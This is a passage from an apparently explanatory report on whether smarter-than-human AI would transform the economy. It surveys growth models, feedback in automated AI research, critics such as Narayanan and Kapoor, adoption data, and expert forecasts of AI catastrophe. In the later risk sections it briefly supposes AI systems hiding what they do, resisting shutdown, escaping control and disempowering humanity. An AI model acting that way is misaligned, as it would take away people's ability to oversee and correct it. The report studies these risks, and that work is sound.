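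But the ceiling rises each time machines take over one more task, and it disappears if they take over all of them. A smarter-than-human intelligence would by definition be better than people at most of the remaining cognitive tasks. The bottlenecks left would be mostly physical, such as experiments, construction and the supply of chips.

Research may also be hard to split up. In the basic equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. Similarly, parts of an AI training run have to wait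 for earlier parts to finish, and a million AI researchers are only useful if they can avoid repeating each other's work.

Trammell adds a variable to the model for the technology of dividing up research and combining the results. If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, an explosion happens as in the simpler model. If it improves more slowly than effort grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion happens later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but he points out that historical data can't establish this, since research effort has never grown fast enough to make coordination the main constraint. One experiment he proposes is to give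 larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem and see when extra agents stop helping.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have made the most direct attempt to find out. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires:

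(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability) > 1

The return to research is λ/β, estimated from growth rates as described above. Software efficiency has roughly tripled every year, meaning that developers need a third as much computing power each year to reach the same performance. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so λ/β is about 1.

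The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. Making software about 2.7 times as efficient, which is one unit on a logarithmic scale, adds about 6.5 points. For the product to exceed 1, each point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. A point is a small improvement, equal to the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

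The productivity gain from each point is the hardest part to measure. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Near the end of that period, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, it comes to 9% per point, a little over half the 15% the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

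But the inputs are uncertain enough to change the finding. The listed estimates of yearly efficiency gains go as high as tenfold. With a tenfold gain and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point. Anthropic's fourfold figure would then put the loop above the threshold. If the true productivity gain is twofold, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers, each point adds only about 4%, which is below both thresholds. So the finding depends quite heavily on how much one trusts engineers' reports about their own productivity.

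The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to be rising. In a July note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Even if AI began to speed up its own improvement, the gains might run out. Some software has limited room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit in an orchard. Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be of any use. In an extreme version, which Cunningham and colleagues also model, capability stops rising once better software needs more computing power than is available, no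 matter how many good ideas the AI researchers have.

The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at the work that improves AI, such as writing and optimising code, where success is easy to check, but far more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. An intelligence explosion of this kind could happen inside a few companies with little effect on economic growth, at least for a while.

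There are also loops outside software, since better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that speed each other up in an economy whose output pays for further research. In its simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This result and that of Cunningham and colleagues don't necessarily conflict, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the software loop is now, when AI does part of the research, while Davidson and colleagues work out what would follow if AI did all of it.

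In *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Forethought roughly estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own. It gives about 50% for better software, about 65% for better chip designs, and about 80% for building more chips. The software loop has the lowest odds, though it gets the most attention and is the fastest because it doesn't require building factories.

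### Fast growth without an intelligence explosion

In growth models, growth can become very fast in at least two ways even if feedback in AI research does not exceed 1. This suggests that whether feedback exceeds 1, which is what most of the debate is about, matters less for the size of the change than people tend to assume.

One way to speed up growth is to make more workers. Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less output than the last. In Hanson's model, owners can turn computers into skilled labour, so the shortage disappears. Doubling the stock of machines then doubles the workforce too. Suppose, for example, that a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year and the owners reinvest half. The economy then grows by 25% a year. Hanson assumed that technology improves at its own steady pace,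 and nothing in his model is smarter than a person.

Trammell and Korinek survey this literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They find, as a robust result, that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. If machines took over only research, the transformation might not happen, although automated research would speed it up once it was under way. Good and Yudkowsky put the emphasis almost the other way round.

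The other way is for research effort to grow very quickly because people keep paying for it. Forethought estimates that, on current trends, the effective number of AI researchers would grow about 25-fold a year. This is the product of a tenfold gain from the falling cost of running a model of given ability and a 2.5-fold gain from more chips. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

In the ideas production function, when λ = 1, the level that technology reaches depends only on the total research effort by people and machines, whatever β is. A century of human effort growing at 4% a year adds up to about 1,300 years of work at today's level. If AI research effort began equal to that of all human researchers and then grew 25-fold a year, it would bring technology to the same level in a little over two and a half years, or just under four if λ = 0.5. Growth could therefore still accelerate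 greatly even if ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured.

The calculation also relies on the trend lasting long enough for research effort to grow about 4,000-fold after AI has matched all human researchers, and on nothing else holding research up. If experiments and other slow work limited the speed-up to a factor of five, as in the 100-day project, the same century of progress would take twenty years. That is much slower than Forethought's forecast, but it would still fit everything from the first antibiotics to the smartphone into about two decades.

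### Why the forecasts differ

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) works out which signs would appear in economic statistics if growth were about to take off, and checks for them. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviews the arguments for and against a roughly tenfold increase in growth. GATE (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, simulates investors who pay for computing power, which lets AI take over more and more tasks. Acemoglu's low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

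| Model | What machines do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | All skilled work, with technology improving at a steady pace | Economy doubles every month to every year |
| Aghion and colleagues | A growing share of tasks that complement one another | Depends on the tasks that remain; an explosion is possible |
| Nordhaus | Information work that may or may not replace other inputs | Explosion "not near" |
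| Erdil and Besiroglu | Nearly everything people do | Tenfold faster growth is plausible, but not certain |
| GATE | A share of tasks that grows with investment in computing | Growth far above any historical rate |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of work in other sectors | Infinite growth within six years |
| Acemoglu | About 5% of tasks within ten years | Productivity up by less than 1% in total |

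The largest disagreement, between Acemoglu and almost everyone else, is about how many tasks AI will do. He estimates that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that it will be profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. He puts average cost savings on them at about 14%, and multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives roughly 0.66%. The same formula gives 25% if AI does half of all tasks with average savings of 50%. Acemoglu was forecasting the effects of the kind of AI that existed in 2024, and he left out any effect on research. His estimate is a reason to doubt that such systems will transform the economy by themselves, but it has little bearing on what a machine that could do nearly all tasks better than people would do to the economy.

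Hanson and Nordhaus disagree about σ, which measures how easily information can replace ordinary inputs to production. Hanson's model allows computers to replace skilled workers completely. Nordhaus regards σ as the key question, and he saw too little sign of such replacement in the data to expect a take-off soon. His tests are sensible, but they would give advance warning only if the take-off approached gradually, and they used data from before the current generation of AI.

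Aghion and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues differ on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. Both accept that bottlenecks slow growth, but Davidson and colleagues find that an explosion still happens if automation advances quickly enough, because machines remove each bottleneck before it slows growth for long. Erdil and Besiroglu start from AI that can already replace human labour broadly, while in GATE each step towards such AI requires investment. Those two differ on how much computing power it would take to automate everything, which nobody can measure yet.

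None of these models covers the quality of intelligence in much detail. Most treat a smarter mind as a larger number of ordinary ones, and Hanson's leaves smarter minds out altogether. Cunningham and colleagues do give a rough conversion rate between quality and number. Older estimates imply that one extra point on the capabilities index is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies of the same model. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, that is equivalent to running between 11 and about 120 times as many copies. The range is wide because the estimates combine two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. It is also unclear whether any such rate holds beyond the human range. If a superintelligence can solve problems that no number of human-level researchers could, no conversion rate exists for those problems, and models that count researchers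 will underestimate what it could do.

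## What could keep the effect small or slow?

The models that predict explosive growth assume that an economy can turn cheap thinking into more of everything else. Critics of the impact claim think this would take decades, or that in some fields no amount of thinking would be enough. Most of their objections apply to smarter humans and emulated brains as well as to AI, though nearly all the evidence so far is about AI.

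### Intelligence and power

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" conflates capability with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, in a passage quoted by the former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025). A brilliant chemist in solitary confinement has a lot of capability but very little power. Like Boyd and colleagues, they credit human success mainly to what people have accumulated, not to biology. They therefore argue that AI should be compared with people who have good tools, including AI.

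In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to elections and other political events, predicting that AI will not forecast them meaningfully better than trained teams with simple software. They think good teams already get nearly all they can from the available information, whereas in chess, huge amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage.

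Scott Alexander disagrees. He co-wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI companies automate AI research and superintelligence soon follows. He argues that nobody's survival on the savannah depended on forecasting contests, so there is no reason to expect human ability at them to be near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor think this misses their point, because they mean people with polling data and computers, whose abilities keep improving.

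A better reply is that people with AI tools may keep up with AI while contributing almost nothing themselves, as happened in chess. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a strong player with a chess program could still beat the program playing alone, but today's programs gain little or nothing from a human partner.

Human control over AI could also weaken. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. But according to *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI systems. An executive who always follows an AI's advice still has the legal authority, but the advice determines what the company does. Even an AI that can't act on its own has more power if the people in charge regularly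 consult it.

The rest of their argument is about speed. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the debate, lists four steps: researchers invent a technique, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and organisations and laws change to fit. A company can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of users in a day, but that doesn't make organisations and laws change any faster. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't slowing it down, because earlier software had already made the easy gains.

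In their reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and think the resulting systems will make today's estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design can't remove bottlenecks outside the AI itself.

Some bottlenecks, such as licensing laws, are external to AI, but many of the delays in adopting it come from its own shortcomings. People have to check its work, it lacks information about how the firm operates, and staff have to learn how to get useful results from it. Firms don't need decades to absorb a good new employee, and a system that could pick up a job the same way would avoid most of these delays.

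Harmful effects may not have to wait for adoption. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, which has the same name as the essay, that an attacker can cause harm without slow organisational change. Their case against catastrophe relies instead on building better defences. The impact claim covers bad effects as well as good ones, so slow adoption by firms answers at most half of it.

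### Can self-improvement keep going?

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), disputes a more specific claim, that self-improving AI will get smarter at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He points out how much growth this requires. In a model of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

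Many things grow faster and faster for a while and then stop. World population was growing this way in 1960, when a famous model implied that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projections that Thorstad cites show population levelling off at around 11 billion.

He thinks a claim this strong needs strong evidence, and he lists obstacles that the growth models also contain: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up everything else, and physical limits apply. In drug research, for example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

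Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

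Thorstad also doubts Chalmers's assumption that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines. Chalmers's evidence was that the difference in ability between Turing and the average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one case, from a time when the easy discoveries in computing had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

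One weakness of the argument from computing power is that its units are arbitrary. On the Elo scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a chess program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and METR has since offered a candidate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete. But nobody knows which scale, if any, tracks a machine's ability to design its successor.

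Thorstad's other points are harder to answer, but they count against an explosion that continues for a very long time, and AI could transform the world without one. In his own example, world population was 1.6 billion in 1900, so if it levels off at 11 billion it will have grown about sevenfold. The 1960 model implied that population would become infinite, but the much smaller actual growth has still changed most of the planet's land surface. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims about AI, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration. If an AI became moderately better than the best scientists and then stopped improving, his view would be confirmed, but there could still be millions of copies of that AI.

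### Waiting for experiments

Some knowledge comes only from trying things and seeing what happens. Developing a new drug, for example, involves some steps that are mostly thinking and others that are mostly waiting. The times below are round numbers for a drug against a disease that progresses slowly.

| Step | Years now | Years with far better thinking | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
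| Finding a compound and testing it in the laboratory | 4 | 0.5 | Cells and animals have to react |
| Small safety trials | 1 | 1 | Side effects take time to appear |
| Medium-sized trials | 2 | 2 | The disease has to respond |
| Large trial | 3 | 3 | Patients have to get better or worse |
| Review by regulators | 1 | 0.25 | Legal procedure |
| Total | 11 | 6.75 | |

Making the thinking almost instant makes the project only about 1.6 times faster. In the real case of Covid-19 vaccines, thinking took an even smaller share of the time. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Most of that time went on manufacturing and trials. In the largest trial, researchers had to wait until enough of the roughly 30,000 volunteers had caught the virus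 in daily life to allow a comparison.

Better thinking can still make the slow steps more productive. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If researchers understood disease well enough to make half of them succeed, the same trials would produce five times as many useful drugs, even if each drug took as long as before. Trials of more effective drugs can also be smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a simple trial needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. Doubling the effect from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore cuts the number of patients needed per group from about 400 to 100.

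Eleven months was very fast for a vaccine. It was possible because governments paid for factories before the trial results were in, and companies overlapped stages they normally run one after another. So part of the usual wait depends on money and organisation, which smarter planners could improve.

Factories, mines and power stations have similar delays. All these delays make it very unlikely that smarter-than-human intelligence would transform medicine or heavy industry within a year, but they matter much less over the following twenty years. A delay postpones the first results without reducing the rate of later ones. Once hundreds of good drugs are in trials at the same time, for example, they finish at the same rate as they entered.

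### Systems nobody can predict

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a perfect theory gives poor forecasts if the starting measurements are slightly off. The length of a useful forecast is roughly:

T = D × log₂(E / e)

where e is the error at the start, E is the largest error that leaves the forecast useful, and D is the time in which errors double.

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If the starting error is a thousandth of the largest tolerable one, it can double about ten times, and the forecast is useful for about 20 days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate allows another ten doublings, which extends the forecast to about 40 days. A further thousandfold improvement extends it to about 60. The gains are smaller in the real atmosphere, because small eddies grow much faster than large storms. This growth in errors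 is one reason exponentially more computing has brought only linear gains in weather prediction.

Wars, elections and markets may be similarly hard to predict, since one person's decision or an illness can change the outcome. If so, no intelligence could plan the next thirty years of politics in detail, and stories in which a superintelligence does so are not believable.

But people get a lot done without long forecasts. A pilot can't predict the turbulence ten minutes ahead, but she can correct the plane's course many times a minute. Engineers also design things to be predictable. A chip works because its makers designed it not to behave chaotically. And where prediction is hard for everybody, even a small advantage can be valuable. A trader who is right 52% of the time about thousands of independent bets can get rich.

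### Is intelligence one quantity?

Some critics deny that a mind can be more or less intelligent, which the objections so far took for granted. They argue that abilities come in many kinds, and that a system can be brilliant at one and hopeless at another. *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* describes intelligence as a resource for solving problems, which need not combine abilities in the way people are used to. For example, a child may have few skills but learn quickly, while an adult with a certain kind of amnesia may have great expertise but learn nothing new. Humans normally learn as they act, but AI developers usually separate learning from acting.

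We can compare things without a single scale, though. Athletic ability isn't a single quantity, but somebody who beats you in all ten events of the decathlon is a better athlete than you. If they win eight events and lose two, whether they are better depends on how much each event matters. We can compare a system that outperforms the best humans across most cognitive work with those humans in the same way, so the idea of smarter-than-human intelligence still makes sense despite the objection.

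AI will probably overtake people at different tasks in different years, with no obvious moment when it becomes smarter overall. Precise dates for that moment are therefore unjustified, as are statements such as "a thousand times smarter than a human". If AI remains weak at tasks that everything else depends on, those weaknesses will also limit what it can do with its strengths.

### Adoption and output so far

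Many more people have access to AI than make much use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that includes tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. But use can rise quickly when a product gets easier to use. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically after ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically in 2025.

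The American economy looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan summarise, noted that growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. These figures show that AI had not yet transformed the economy, though national averages can hide large changes in a few occupations.

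AI is furthest ahead in software, which also has the best data. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did afterwards. The first generation of tools completed lines as the developer typed, the second wrote code alongside the developer, and the third worked on its own. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

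| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits led to a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months after release did not. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

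They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks at the later stages, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. That figure would limit the speed-up to about 1.7 times in the earlier example of a project with 80% of its work automated. Stronger tools have not eased the bottleneck so far. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%, a little over a quarter as much. With all three generations of tools, releases rose by only a sixth as much as commits.

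The study is observational, so developers who adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that matching doesn't account for, although the two groups followed similar trends beforehand. It also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. But it is good evidence that AI can make one stage of a job many times faster without increasing the final output much.

### What the slow start can tell us

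Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that today's AI would have slow effects, and the data fit that prediction, but their opponents predicted much the same thing. In November 2025, the two groups agreed in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define this as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. Until then, people will move to the tasks that AI can't do, and those tasks will set the pace of change.

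Slow effects in 2026 are only weak evidence that change will always be gradual, because they were also likely if change will become abrupt later. Suppose the two theories seemed equally likely to you at first, and slow effects had a probability of 95% if change will always be gradual and 85% if it will become abrupt. Seeing slow effects should then raise your confidence in the gradual theory from 50% to about 53%.

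The bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues found is largely people reviewing code and deciding what to release. Those are cognitive tasks, so a system that exceeded humans across the board would be better at them too. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about adoption. It argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make AI continuous with past technologies. The data are better evidence about obstacles that would remain however clever the machine was, such as regulation, liability and how much time people have to try new apps.

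Strong evidence would have to come from work in which AI does every cognitive step at least as well as the best people. If AI systems wrote, reviewed and released software at that level, an increase of only 30% in the amount of useful software would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while an increase as fast as that in the number of commits would count strongly against it. Companies that run almost entirely on AI and compete against ordinary companies would be another good test, because they could skip the reorganisation that slows ordinary companies down.

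The self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues looked for would be the key evidence about self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, but they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if such acceleration occurs.

The joint statement shows that the disagreement depends on how soon each group expects strong AGI. Both groups think that it probably won't arrive before 2029, and that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all. At the time, three of the AI 2027 authors had median dates for its arrival of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer, because they think an AI can learn to do everything people do only through long experience in the real world, and that laboratories can't speed this up.

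In the long run, though, they expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks, much as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones, with people still controlling the machines and deciding what to use them for. A change on that scale is very large by this report's standard, so even the best-known sceptics mainly dispute how long it would take and who would be in charge.

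## How good or bad do forecasters and risk researchers expect it to be?

A change on the scale of the industrial revolution could end most infectious disease or kill billions of people, and growth models can't predict which. Nobody has seen a smarter-than-human intelligence arrive, so researchers who want probabilities for these outcomes have mostly had to ask people for their opinions. Estimates of the chance of human extinction range from well under 1% to near certainty, depending on who answers and on the exact question.

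### Estimates up to 2022

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. They asked how likely each of several dangers was to kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. Among individual dangers, superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons had the highest median estimates for extinction, at 5% each.

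In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the part due to AI at 1 in 10. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other disaster that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as a collapse with no recovery. Ord has explained the AI figure as roughly a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that it then goes irreversibly wrong.

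The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a more careful exercise, ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It included specialists in the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts alone, argued in teams and then revised their forecasts. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, says they asked separately about extinction and catastrophe. Catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

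| Who answered | Outcome | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 8% |
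| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4% |

The specialists' median estimate for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters answered about all three risks, but each specialist figure comes from experts on that risk, so comparing the specialists' figures across risks also means comparing professions.

Both groups, like Ord and the Oxford participants, thought AI was more likely than engineered pandemics or nuclear war to cause extinction. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. By their figures, roughly one in 54 nuclear catastrophes and one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction. Similarly, the 2008 participants gave nuclear war a 10% chance of killing a billion people and a 1% chance of killing everyone, but gave AI 5% for both. A likely reason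 is that a nuclear war would leave survivors in remote places, while a hostile AI could keep looking for them.

### What AI researchers say now

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Its main question was how likely it is that AI progress will, with no deadline set, wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

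A modest shift in opinion could have doubled the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Only 51% of respondents in 2024 gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean was already 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and another quarter 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. He is right about the size of the spread, but three-quarters of the researchers put the chance at 1% or higher, and nobody would approve a drug or a bridge with a 1% chance of killing everyone.

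More of these researchers were worried about misuse than about AI escaping control. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. For the next five years, 34% preferred faster global development of AI and 34% preferred slower.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no overall probability of catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the report found that current systems aren't capable of causing a loss of control. They would need to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. This is reassuring only about the systems of February 2026. The report also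 warns that particular abilities can appear suddenly while overall performance improves steadily. For example, language models became much better at adding large numbers as soon as people prompted them to work step by step.

### Harms and benefits from the same panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey of experts since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes them as computer scientists, economists and technologists, and the institute also questions superforecasters and members of the public. In two recent waves, it asked what would happen if AI progress up to 2030 were slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, so the rapid column below is close to a forecast of the effects of smarter-than-human AI.

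The figures for harm come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026. The figures for benefits come from the institute's survey a month later, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
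| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The panel did not give separate figures for pandemics and nuclear war, and separating such risks may be getting harder. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, for example, the deaths would count toward both engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes. Others disagreed and treated the older dangers as large risks even without AI.

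Even with rapid progress, the experts expected only modest changes in some areas. Their median forecast for economic growth in rich countries in 2050 was 5% a year, far below the explosive rates in some economic models. They expected average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, to stay almost flat. Many doubted that new treatments would do much in the near term against diseases that persist because of poverty and weak health systems.

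We can roughly compare the risk with the extra years of life for an American with 40 years left to live. Rapid progress raises the chance of a catastrophe by 8 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of the population, this person's chance of dying in it would rise by 0.8 percentage points, an average loss of about four months. If it killed everyone, the average loss would be a little over three years. Both losses are smaller than the ten-year gain in life expectancy, though that forecast is for 2100, and someone who is already middle-aged would gain much less. The comparison also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Someone who gives those future generations great weight, as Ord does, could accept all the panel's numbers and still think the risk far too high.

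The panel also estimated the overall size of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10. The industrial revolution presumably belongs at level 8 or 9, so the chance of an impact at least that large by 2040 is about 70% if it belongs at level 8 and 35% if at level 9. These estimates include cases where AI never surpasses people, so the chance given smarter-than-human AI should be higher.

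Most of the experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) expected AI to be somewhat or very positive for the United States over twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

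### Why the numbers are so far apart

Some of the spread in estimates comes from who answers. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked several groups of experts the same questions. The average probability of an existential catastrophe from human-level machine intelligence was 18% across all respondents, but 8% among those picked from the hundred most-cited AI authors. Before a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question that AI Impacts uses. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about extinction from AI than most.

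Statements by individuals are even less representative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger knows the technology well, but people who think the risk is negligible seldom take jobs like his.

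AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting everyone who published at six venues, whatever they think about risk. It sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of recipients answered. In the 2023 round, most of the groups it could compare replied at similar rates. But no one knows whether worried researchers replied more often than unworried ones, because the opinions of those who didn't reply are unknown. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, since those companies now publish less.

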